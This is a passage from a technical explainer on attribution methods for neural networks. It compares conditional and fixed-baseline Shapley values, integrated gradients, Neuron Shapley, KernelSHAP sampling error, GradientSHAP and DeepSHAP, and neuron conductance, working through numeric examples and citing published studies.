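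Conditioning can give credit to an input that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is a model with inputs x and y and output y². The data consists of (1, 1) and (1, 2), which are equally common, and (5, 5), which is very rare, so the average output is about 2.5. For the input (5, 5), the output is 25, so the Shapley values sum to about 22.5. Learning either x = 5 or y = 5 identifies the row, so each input gets about 11.25, whereas x gets 0 with a fixed baseline.

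The same effect appeared in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The fitted model used only three of the measurements. Conditioning gave nonzero credit to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

Sparse data make this worse. If none of an example's input values occurs in any other example, any single value identifies it, and all the inputs get equal credit whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried also matching examples that were close to the one being explained, but the attributions then depended on how close a match had to be.

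Their claim that conditioning also violates linearity is less convincing, because their comparison changes the players along with the function. They compare attributions for y² + x, where both inputs are players, with those for y², where only y is a player, and for x, where only x is. If both inputs are players for all three functions, each input gets 11.25 from y², 2 from x and 13.25 from the sum, as linearity requires.

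Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument against conditioning. Observing one input changes what we expect of the others, but setting it does not affect them. To find out how a model responds to an input, we need the effect of setting it, so we must draw the other inputs from the data without regard to its value. In their example, the model outputs x₁, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. When both are 1, conditioning gives x₂ a credit of 1/4, while a background average gives it 0.

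Other researchers want inputs to get credit for indirect influence of this kind. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both conditioning and background averaging. Conditioning requires a further model of how the inputs are related, and background averaging evaluates the network on inputs unlike the data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that background averaging often creates combinations that could never occur. In the small data set above, (1, 0, 1) never occurs, but the activation of 2 at that point still affects the Shapley values. Recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for decision trees, use background averaging by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

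Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for the input attribution of a hidden unit, because the aim is to explain what the network computes rather than what can be inferred about one input from another. Of the three definitions, only the fixed baseline also matches ordinary integrated gradients, so it is the right one for comparing Shapley values with integrated gradients.

### Edges and the diagonal

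With a fixed baseline, Shapley values are also averages over paths. The eight coalitions of the three-input unit are the corners of a cube, with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. Each order in which the inputs can join is a path along the edges. Only one input changes on each edge, so a path method credits that input with the whole change in the output, which is its marginal contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) defines the Shapley method as the average over all n! edge paths. Integrated gradients use the diagonal path through the inside of the cube.

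Splitting each input into smaller steps connects Shapley values to integrated gradients. Suppose each of the three inputs goes from 0 to 1 in two steps of 0.5, and all six steps are players that can join in any order. Adding up the Shapley values of each input's steps gives (0.807, −0.813, 0.807). With ten steps per input, the result is (0.904, −1.007, 0.904). As the steps get smaller, a random order tends to raise all three inputs at about the same rate, so most routes stay close to the diagonal and the result approaches the integrated gradients values, (1, −1.2, 1). Sun and Sundararajan give this argument for functions that are regular enough.

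Shapley values can also be written as an integral along a diagonal. Guillermo Owen's theorem, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to estimate them, lets every other player be present independently with probability t. The Shapley value of a player is its expected marginal contribution, averaged over t from 0 to 1. For x₂ in the three-input unit, the expected contribution is

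(1 − t)² × 0 + 2t(1 − t) × (−1) + t² × (−1.2)

and its integral is −1/3 − 0.4 = −0.733. At the halfway point, integrated gradients set every input to half its value, while Owen's formula has each of the other inputs fully on half of the time. A ReLU can respond very differently to these two situations.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the diagonal. Shapley values give 1/2 to each, because neither input can raise the minimum without the other. They consider the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. (Sundararajan and Najmi give Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at (5, 1). These are wrong for a zero baseline, and the correct values are again 1/2 each.)

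Drawing on earlier work in cost sharing, Sundararajan and Najmi show that one axiom can decide between fixed-baseline Shapley values and integrated gradients. Under some technical conditions, adding *demand monotonicity* to linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance leaves only fixed-baseline Shapley values, while adding proportionality instead leaves only integrated gradients. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input must not reduce its attribution.

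Integrated gradients can violate demand monotonicity on a unit that saturates. For example, with x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, the output min(1, max(0, x₁ − x₂)) is 1 at both x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 3. The integrated gradients share of x₁ falls from 2 to 1.5, while its Shapley value stays at 1. Shapley values can violate proportionality, as (0.767, −0.733, 0.767) shows. Demand monotonicity looks easier to defend for a hidden unit because it only restricts the direction in which a share can move, whereas proportionality fixes the whole division.

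Edge paths have practical drawbacks. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single path for a 100 × 100 pixel image takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, compared with 20 to 300 gradient calculations for integrated gradients. The paths also pass through images that combine some pixels from the photograph with others from the baseline, and these may look like nothing in the training data. If the baseline is black, points on the diagonal are darker versions of the photograph, which usually differ less from the training data.

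### Hidden units as players

To measure the importance of hidden units, we can treat them as the players and the class score as the payoff. In the earlier network, the class score is 10v − 2u, with activations u = 4 and v = 1. If an absent unit has an activation of 0, adding u changes the score by −8 and adding v changes it by 10, whichever is added first. These changes are therefore the Shapley values, and they equal the importances we found before.

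In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou used the network's accuracy over many images as the payoff instead of the class score on one image, so their values measure how much a unit contributes to accuracy across a whole data set. The players were the 17,216 filters, or channels, of the image classifier Inception-v3. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, without retraining the network.

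The filters of all layers were players in a single game, because treating one layer's units as inputs would miss interactions between layers. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou estimated these values by removing filters in random orders. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to ruin Inception-v3's accuracy, so once accuracy had fallen below a threshold, they counted all remaining contributions in that order as zero. In effect, a filter's value reflects what it adds to a nearly complete network. The calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. They put the total at about 4.5 × 10⁷ forward passes, but the 3,000 orders and fewer than 1,500 removals per order that they report come to at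 most about 4.5 × 10⁶ evaluations, each on 128 images.

Conductance took 19 hours on the same cluster, and about twice as many filters had to be removed before accuracy fell to chance. This comparison favours Shapley values, because the test removes filters and measures accuracy, which is also how the values were estimated. It shows that Shapley values are good at finding filters whose removal lowers accuracy, but not that conductance is wrong about how filters contribute to the class score.

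Changing the payoff changes which filters rank highest. For a network that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a data set balanced across gender and skin colour as the payoff. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. For Inception-v3, they also used a payoff based on an attacker's success in causing errors by subtly altering images. The filters' values for this payoff had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their values for accuracy.

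Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) apply this design to ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*. The network learns a series of tasks, and after each one they freeze the filters with the highest values so that later training can't overwrite them. When they split ImageNet into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 40.15% for a method that stores 20,000 old images and trains on them again.

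*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) presents Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, a general software package for the same kind of calculation. Its simplest experiment uses a network with 200 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. Removing a unit means setting its activation to zero, and the payoff is accuracy. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%, so accuracy depended on more of the units.

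They then applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight subnetworks called *experts*. The model sends each piece of text to two experts in every layer. The players were all 256 experts, and the payoffs were the model's performance on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Running 1,000 random orders took just under nine days on one A100 processor. Removing a single expert near the input lowered average accuracy across these tasks by 16%, from 87.8%. Removing all seven other experts in the same layer caused no significant loss.

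To test the values on new problems, they ranked the experts by contribution to arithmetic, then removed some while the model solved school maths problems. The intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing the 40 highest-ranked lowered it to zero. The ranking therefore carried over to a harder task, although the low-ranked experts still contributed as a group.

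Ghorbani and Zou replace an absent unit's activation with its average, while Dixit and colleagues replace it with zero. As with ablation, this choice affects the result. For example, a unit that has an activation of 1 on every image and adds 5 to the class score gets a credit of 5 if its activation is replaced with zero, but no credit if it is replaced with the average. Zero is suitable for measuring everything a unit contributes, including a constant amount, and the average for measuring what its variation from image to image contributes.

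### Redundant units

Ablating units one at a time takes much less compute than calculating Shapley values, because it needs only one extra evaluation per unit. Ghorbani and Zou compared the two approaches on four image classes, including zebras and dumbbells. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing those that looked most important in single ablations.

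Shapley values can give credit to hidden units that single ablations miss because the units can replace each other. Suppose the class score is F = min(1, h₁ + h₂), and both hidden units have an activation of 1. Setting either to 0 leaves the score at 1, so neither unit appears to matter when ablated alone. Setting both to 0 lowers the score to 0. In the Shapley calculation, the first unit added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each unit has a value of 0.5 when averaged over the two possible orders.

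Ablation measures only what a unit adds when it joins last. With two units, the Shapley value is the average of what it adds first and what it adds last, and this average can hide how the units work together:

| Class score, with h₁ = h₂ = 1 | One unit added alone | Drop after ablating one | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h₁ + h₂): either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
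| (h₁ + h₂)/2: each adds its own part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(h₁, h₂): both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, so they can't show whether the units are redundant. The interaction can, because it compares the units' joint effect with their separate effects. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions don't reveal this kind of dependence and suggest analysing pairs of units.

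The difference matters for pruning, which removes unimportant parts of a network to make it smaller. *SHAPE* (2026), which presents a method for pruning experts from language models, says Shapley values capture redundancy better than rankings by size. Shapley values do give redundant units some credit, but each unit's credit shrinks as the number of copies grows. If ten units can each produce the whole class score of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.1. Removing every unit with a value below 0.2 would delete all ten and reduce the score to zero. Recomputing the values after each removal avoids this, because the last remaining copy has a value of 1.

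## KernelSHAP: accuracy against number of model evaluations

Exact Shapley values for n players require the payoffs of all 2ⁿ coalitions, or about 10³⁰ payoffs for 100 players. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values for all players at once by evaluating a sample of coalitions and fitting a linear model to their payoffs. It needs only forward passes through the network, not gradients, so it works for any payoff. The drawback is that the estimates depend on which coalitions are sampled.

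### Shapley values as a regression

The linear model predicts that a coalition's payoff is v(∅), the payoff with nobody present, plus one number φᵢ for each member. KernelSHAP chooses these numbers to minimise the weighted squared error

Σ w(s) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²

The outer sum runs over every coalition S except the empty one and the full one, the inner sum runs over the members of S, and s is the size of S. The weight, called the Shapley kernel, is

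w(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The formula would divide by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which amounts to giving them infinite weight. KernelSHAP therefore makes the model fit those two exactly, through the completeness constraint φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(all) − v(∅).

The kernel gives most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With ten players, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. With three players, every coalition in the sum has a weight of 1/3, so the fit is ordinary least squares.

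If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. Because the weights depend only on size, the equations for the minimum can be solved by hand. Each player starts with an equal share of v(all) − v(∅), and each coalition S then changes φᵢ by v(S) − v(∅) multiplied by

- w(s) × (n − s)/(n − 1) if i is in S
- −w(s) × s/(n − 1) if i is not in S

The Shapley formula uses only the difference between the payoff of a coalition S without player i and the payoff after i joins, so the multipliers on these two payoffs must be equal in size and opposite in sign. This requires w(s + 1) × (n − s − 1) = w(s) × s, which the Shapley kernel satisfies. Both multipliers then have size s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the Shapley weight for i joining S. Other weights that depend only on coalition size would still give a linear, symmetric and complete division, but they could give credit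 to a player that never changes the payoff.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) reports that game theorists knew about this regression by 1988. Lundberg and Lee brought it to machine learning with an incomplete proof, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a complete one.

### A sample from the three-input unit

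At the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the three-input unit has an activation of 0.8, and its exact Shapley values are (0.767, −0.733, 0.767). Suppose we evaluate only four of the six coalitions in the regression: {x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The unit's activations for these are 1, 0, 0 and 2.

The first coalition fits best if φ₁ = 1. The second fits best if φ₂ + φ₃ = 0, which means φ₁ = 0.8 because the three values must add up to 0.8. Least squares gives the midpoint, φ₁ = 0.9. In the same way, {x₂} fits best if φ₂ = 0 and {x₁, x₃} fits best if φ₂ = −1.2, so least squares gives φ₂ = −0.6. Completeness then gives φ₃ = 0.5.

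The estimate is therefore (0.9, −0.6, 0.5). The inputs x₁ and x₃ play identical roles in this unit, but this sample gives them different values, and x₃ appears to be the least important input by magnitude. The error vector is 25% as long as the vector of exact values.

Adding {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} removes the error. These coalitions give values of 1 and 0.8 for φ₃, so the three averages are now 0.9, −0.6 and 0.9. Their sum is 1.2, which is 0.4 too high, so the fit lowers each by 0.133 to reach the exact values.

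Both versions of the sample pair each coalition with its complement, the players left out, and *paired sampling* does this deliberately. Each pair measures what the coalition adds when no other players are present and what it adds when all the others are, and the fit uses the average. If a player in the coalition interacts with one outside it, the first measurement includes none of their interaction and the second includes all of it, so the average gives each player half, as the Shapley value does.

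This stops working when three players interact. The Shapley value gives each of them a third of the interaction, but the average for any single player still contains half. The three-input unit has a three-way interaction of 0.8, and we can separate it from the rest:

| Part of the activation | Exact Shapley values | Estimate from the four coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs and pairs | (0.5, −1, 0.5) | (0.5, −1, 0.5) |
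| Three-way interaction | (0.267, 0.267, 0.267) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| Total | (0.767, −0.733, 0.767) | (0.9, −0.6, 0.5) |

The whole error comes from the three-way interaction. With this sample, KernelSHAP assigns half of the interaction to x₁, half to x₂ and none to x₃.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that if no interaction involves more than two players, paired KernelSHAP is exact once the sample contains n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements. Including the empty and full coalitions, this takes 2n evaluations, or 200 for 100 players. If different samples of this kind give different estimates, the payoff must contain interactions among three or more players.

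Mayer and Wüthrich also prove the same result for PermutationSHAP, which averages marginal contributions over random orders and pairs each order with its reverse. For the three-input unit, averaging over the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and its reverse gives (0.9, −1, 0.9). When the payoff is a sum of parts that depend on separate groups of players, every order in PermutationSHAP gives each group the right total, whereas KernelSHAP can move credit between groups. However, in their ten-player example, where they counted evaluations, paired KernelSHAP was more efficient than PermutationSHAP.

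### Bias and variance

An estimator can go wrong by being off on average (bias) or by scattering around the right answer (variance). For the three-input unit, there are three ways to choose two complementary pairs out of three:

| Pairs in the sample | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} with {x₂, x₃}; {x₂} with {x₁, x₃} | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| {x₁} with {x₂, x₃}; {x₃} with {x₁, x₂} | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 |
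| {x₂} with {x₁, x₃}; {x₃} with {x₁, x₂} | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.767** | **−0.733** | **0.767** |

The average is exactly right although every row is wrong, so all the error here is variance.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found nearly the same pattern on real data. They ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census income model and found negligible bias. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved this rate for large samples. They also showed that KernelSHAP is not strictly unbiased, because a random sample can contain too few distinct coalitions to determine the values, so the estimate has no well-defined average.

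Covert and Lee also built a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but on four data sets it needed 24 to 1,269 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, give a framework that explains the gap. The original's error depends on how far the payoffs depart from the best additive fit, while the unbiased version's error depends on the payoffs themselves. If the payoff is a plain sum of the players' contributions, the original is exact once the sample determines the fit, but the unbiased version still has sampling noise.

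Paired sampling reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average in the same experiments. The evidence that pairing helps at the same number of evaluations is mainly experimental. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the variance for large samples, but they compare a given number of pairs with the same number of single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. Covert and Lee compare the two at the same number of evaluations, but their result applies only to their unbiased version of KernelSHAP, and only for payoffs that meet an extra condition.

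Since most of the error is variance, the spread across repeated runs gives a fair estimate of it. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. For the three-input unit that gap is 1.5, so the threshold would be 0.015. Sampling to that threshold would easily separate x₁ from x₂, but it could not settle the order of x₁ and x₃, because their true values are equal and any random error puts one ahead.

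Another way to check for sampling error is to compare two estimators. Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that make predictions from relational databases in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*. KernelSHAP and sampling over random orders often ranked the database columns similarly, although methods agreed less on classification than on regression. Because both estimate the same Shapley values, agreement between them is evidence only of low sampling error.

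### How the required sample grows

KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee chose this rule because it seemed sensible, but did not prove that it was efficient. Musco and Witter instead draw coalitions by *leverage score*, a standard measure of how much one row of data can affect a regression. Computing these scores normally requires going through all 2ⁿ coalitions, but they found that a coalition of size s has score 1/C(n, s). They can therefore sample by picking a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size.

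The two rules differ a lot for large n. With 100 players, KernelSHAP takes about 20% of its draws from coalitions of 1 or 99 players, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP. There are only 200 such coalitions, so KernelSHAP soon redraws the same ones unless the software prevents repeats.

Musco and Witter prove that, for a fixed probability of success, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of n log n + n/ε evaluations to bring the regression's total squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of its minimum. From this they show that the squared error in the estimated Shapley values is at most εγ times the squared length of the exact vector, where γ measures how poorly the best additive model fits the payoffs. γ is 0 for a purely additive payoff and about 0.29 for the three-input unit. In their experiments, all the regression-based estimators had larger errors when γ was larger.

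*Adalina* (2026) shows that, for n players, on the order of n log n/ε² evaluations are enough for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP to keep the length of its error vector within ε. The constants are large. For 100 players and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound requires about 1.4 million evaluations to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Ordinary KernelSHAP usually needs far fewer, so the bound is more useful for showing how the number of evaluations grows than for choosing how many to run.

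Liu and colleagues give a different guarantee, which covers ordinary KernelSHAP. With m evaluations, the mean squared error is approximately V/m, where V depends on the sampling rule and on how far the payoffs depart from the additive fit. They show that this approximation is reliable once m is on the order of n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP, or n log² n for Leverage SHAP. Even then, the error can be large if V is large.

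Their proof assumes that the payoffs are bounded, that V grows in proportion to n, that the method draws coalitions one at a time rather than in pairs, and that the regression includes a penalty to keep its solution unique. The sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the higher power of the logarithm doesn't prove that KernelSHAP needs more samples than Leverage SHAP. The results also don't specify constants, so they show how the number of evaluations grows with n but not how many are needed. Going from 10 to 100 players multiplies n log² n by 40 and n log⁴ n by 160, while the number of coalitions grows by a factor of about 10²⁷.

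### Measured errors and default budgets

To measure errors directly, Musco and Witter used boosted decision trees, for which a specialised algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values even with many inputs. They ran each estimator 100 times with a budget of ten evaluations per player. The table gives the median length of the error vector as a percentage of the length of the exact vector, for three of their eight data sets. (They report the squares of these errors.)

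| Data set | Players | Evaluations | Basic KernelSHAP | SHAP library's KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 100 | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| NHANES I (health survey) | 79 | 790 | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 1,010 | 30% | 13% | 10% |

The library's version of KernelSHAP is much more accurate than the basic one because it pairs coalitions and avoids repeating them. Leverage SHAP does both as well, so its remaining advantage over the library's version comes mostly from its sampling rule. In a separate test on Leverage SHAP, pairing alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more.

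Errors may be larger for hidden units than in this experiment. The trees had a maximum depth of four, so each path through a tree tested at most four inputs, and no interaction could involve more than four. Interactions inside a deep network can involve many more, and paired sampling does not remove the error from interactions among three or more players.

Newer estimators are more accurate for the same number of model evaluations. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression. This makes the regression larger, since 100 players have 4,950 pairs, and the number of evaluations needed for its accuracy guarantee grows with the number of terms. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simpler model whose Shapley values are easy to calculate, then corrects that model's errors by sampling. With a tree-based model and enough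 samples, its error could be several orders of magnitude below that of Leverage SHAP. Liu and colleagues use a fifth of the evaluations for a pilot sample to decide which coalition sizes to sample more heavily. Their method had the lowest error at most budgets on six benchmarks, including a vision transformer.

SHAP, the Python library that made KernelSHAP popular, evaluates 2n + 2,048 coalitions by default. This covers every coalition for up to 11 players and gives about 22 evaluations per player for 100 players. If the error keeps falling with the square root of the sample size, the default would reduce the 13% in the table to about 8 or 9%. For the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image, the default is 8,192 evaluations, fewer than three per input. Each evaluation runs the network once for every background example, so 100 examples require 100 network runs per evaluation.

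Another default, feature selection, matters more for comparisons between methods. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP has kept only the ten players that look most important and assigned the others zero. If 20 inputs each contribute 0.05 to an activation of 1, the ten values it keeps must still add up to 1, so they average 0.1 each. A larger sample doesn't fix this, so a comparison between KernelSHAP and integrated gradients needs the selection turned off.

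Captum's *KernelShap* uses 25 samples by default, whatever the number of players. With 100 players, 25 coalitions can't determine the values, because completeness leaves 99 of them free. By contrast, ModelOriented's R software for sampled Shapley values keeps sampling until the results are precise enough and reports their standard errors.

### What more evaluations cannot fix

Sampling error shrinks as the number of model evaluations grows. The choice of players and baseline determines what the estimates converge to, so more evaluations can't correct a poor choice of either.

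Users often reduce the number of players by grouping inputs. van Batenburg gives the example of a 256 × 256 greyscale image divided into four squares, where an absent square turns black. This reduces the number of coalitions from 2 to the power of 65,536 to 16, but gives only one value for the 16,384 pixels in each square. Liu and colleagues divided small colour images into 16 patches, so they could evaluate all 65,536 coalitions and get exact values to test against. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* lets users define such groups with a feature mask. Hidden units can also be grouped by channel, so a layer with 12,288 units in 12 channels has only 4,096 coalitions.

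Grouping players makes the result coarser and can also change how credit is divided, because a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values. Suppose x₁ and x₂ of the three-input unit become one player. The activation is 0 with the group alone, 1 with x₃ alone and 0.8 with both. The group therefore has a Shapley value of (0 − 0.2)/2 = −0.1, and x₃ has a value of (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. Separately, x₁ and x₂ had values that added up to 0.033, so grouping them changes the sign of their combined value. It also raises the value of x₃ from 0.767 to 0.9, although x₃ is not in the group.

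Integrated gradients don't have this problem, because a group's share is the sum of its members' shares. To compare the methods on patches, we can therefore calculate integrated gradients for single pixels and add them up, but we have to calculate Shapley values with the patches as players.

The baseline also affects the values to which KernelSHAP converges. With the baseline (0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), the exact Shapley values of the three-input unit are (0.4, 0, 0.4). When absent inputs take their values from a random sample of background examples, that sample adds a separate error. Using more examples reduces this error, but sampling more coalitions doesn't.

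### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

Two faster methods use the network's internals instead of treating it as a black box. GradientSHAP repeatedly picks a random baseline from a set of examples and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages the results. Captum's *GradientShap* also adds random noise to the input. SHAP calls its version expected gradients and describes it as an adaptation of integrated gradients. Each sample takes one gradient calculation, which covers all the inputs. Captum also has a version for a single hidden unit, which uses the gradient of that unit's activation.

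DeepSHAP, which Captum calls DeepLIFT SHAP, averages DeepLIFT attributions over a set of baselines. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms* page, it approximates Shapley values for a linearised version of the network.

Both methods assume that the inputs are independent. GradientSHAP also assumes that the inputs' effects add up without interactions, which is false for the three-input unit. With a single zero baseline and no added noise, GradientSHAP is integrated gradients with randomly chosen points, and every point gives (1, −1.2, 1). DeepSHAP gives the same answer, because DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients for a single unit. More samples don't bring either method closer to the Shapley values of (0.767, −0.733, 0.767). Close agreement between integrated gradients and "SHAP values" computed with GradientSHAP is therefore expected, and is little evidence of how integrated gradients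 compare with true Shapley values.

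## Neuron conductance and its variants

Integrated gradients of a hidden unit divide the unit's activation among the inputs and leave the class out of the calculation. Conductance starts from the integrated gradients of the class score and keeps only the part that flows through the unit. For a class score F, an input x, a baseline x′ and a hidden unit h, the conductance of h for input i is

Condᵢ(h) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dt

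Both derivatives are evaluated at the point x′ + t(x − x′), which moves along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Condᵢ(h) measures the attribution to input feature i that passes through the unit. Summing it over all input features gives the unit's total conductance, Cond(h), which measures the unit's importance.

### Splitting integrated gradients with the chain rule

Dhamdhere and colleagues derived the formula by splitting the gradient inside integrated gradients. If the class score depends on the inputs only through one layer of units h₁, …, hₘ, the chain rule gives

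∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Putting this sum into the formula for IGᵢ produces one integral per unit, and each of them is Condᵢ(hⱼ). The conductances of a layer therefore form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. For the network with u = max(0, 3a + b), v = max(0, a) and class score 10v − 2u, at a = b = 1 with a zero baseline, the table is:

| | Through u | Through v | Integrated gradients |
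|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | −6 | 10 | 4 |
| Input b | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total conductance** | **−8** | **10** | **2** |

Each row sums to the integrated gradients value for one input, and each column sums to the total conductance of one unit. The whole table sums to the change in the class score.

Dhamdhere and colleagues used both the entries and the column totals to study a model that rates the sentiment of reviews. For the sentence "this is not good", they found three filters whose total conductance was high and came mainly from the words "not good". They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the model to see whether these filters played the same role there. The sentences with high conductance for the three filters often contained a negation or a weakened claim, though there were some stray errors.

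### A path through the space of activations

Computed directly, the table is expensive. A 32 × 32 colour image and a layer of 12,288 units have about 38 million pairs of input and unit, and each pair needs a derivative at every step along the line. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly and limited one experiment to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar and colleagues removed most of the cost of total conductance with a short proof:

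1. As t increases, input i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This factor is therefore dxᵢ/dt, and it can go inside the integral.
2. The derivative ∂F/∂h is the same for every input, so it can come out of the sum over inputs:

   Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × [Σᵢ (∂h/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/dt)] dt

3. By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is dh/dt, the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line. Hence

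   Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dt) dt

The last formula is a path method with hidden units in place of inputs. The path consists of the activations that the layer produces as the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. Nonlinearities usually bend the path of the activations.

No derivative with respect to an input remains, so software can approximate the integral with n steps:

Cond(h) ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂h(x⁽ᵏ⁾) × [h(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − h(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)], for k = 1, …, n

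Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is x′ + (k/n)(x − x′). Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass from the class score to the layer, which together cover all of the layer's units. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses this form to apply Captum's layer conductance to models that process images and text.

The shortcut gives each unit's total conductance over all inputs, but not how much comes from each input. Lundstrom and colleagues extended it to groups of inputs, such as a patch of an image. At each point on the line from the baseline to the input, they move only the patch's pixels by a small step and record how much each unit's activation changes. They then multiply that change by ∂F/∂h and sum over the steps to get the part of the patch's attribution that passes through each unit.

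One test used a photograph of two traffic lights that ResNet-152 labelled with a confidence of 0.981. The units of a convolutional layer were ranked by their conductance for a patch around the right-hand light, and the top 1% were set to zero. The confidence rose slightly to 0.996, and the integrated gradients map moved to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% by total conductance instead lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the map over a broad area. This is only one photograph, but it shows that the units with the highest conductance for a patch can differ from those most important to the classification.

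Lundstrom and colleagues also point out that the path of the activations may not be monotone. A unit in a later layer can switch on and then off again as the input moves along the line. Suppose the input x goes from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1. One unit's activation equals x, while another's rises linearly from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls linearly back to 0 at x = 1. The class score is the product of the two activations, so it is 0 at both ends. The first unit has a conductance of 0.5 and the second has −0.5, so a unit can have a large conductance even when it is inactive on the actual input. Ablating the second unit would change nothing, and its Shapley value is 0.

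Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues applied total conductance to MonoBERT, a language model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query, in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024). They explain the integral with the rule of thumb that a neuron is important if its activation changes over the same part of the line as the model's output. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) repeats this explanation and adds that a refinement called Integrated Decision Gradients takes most of its steps where the model's decision changes.

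The rule fails when units cancel each other out. If two units both equal x and the class score is their difference, the score stays at 0 along the whole line, but their conductances are 1 and −1. Conductance depends on whether a unit changes while the score is sensitive to it.

Vast and colleagues also had to choose a baseline, since a search query has no obvious equivalent of a black image. They wanted an input to which the model assigned equal probabilities of "relevant" and "not relevant". Averaged over 1,000 examples, the gap between the two probabilities was 1 for the original text. It stayed at 1 when they blanked out only the query, fell to 0.67 when they replaced every token with a zero vector, and fell to 0.21 when they replaced every token with padding. They chose padding, the most neutral option they tried, but the model still gives it a higher probability of "relevant", so the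 conductances leave out part of the evidence for relevance.

### When the conductances add up

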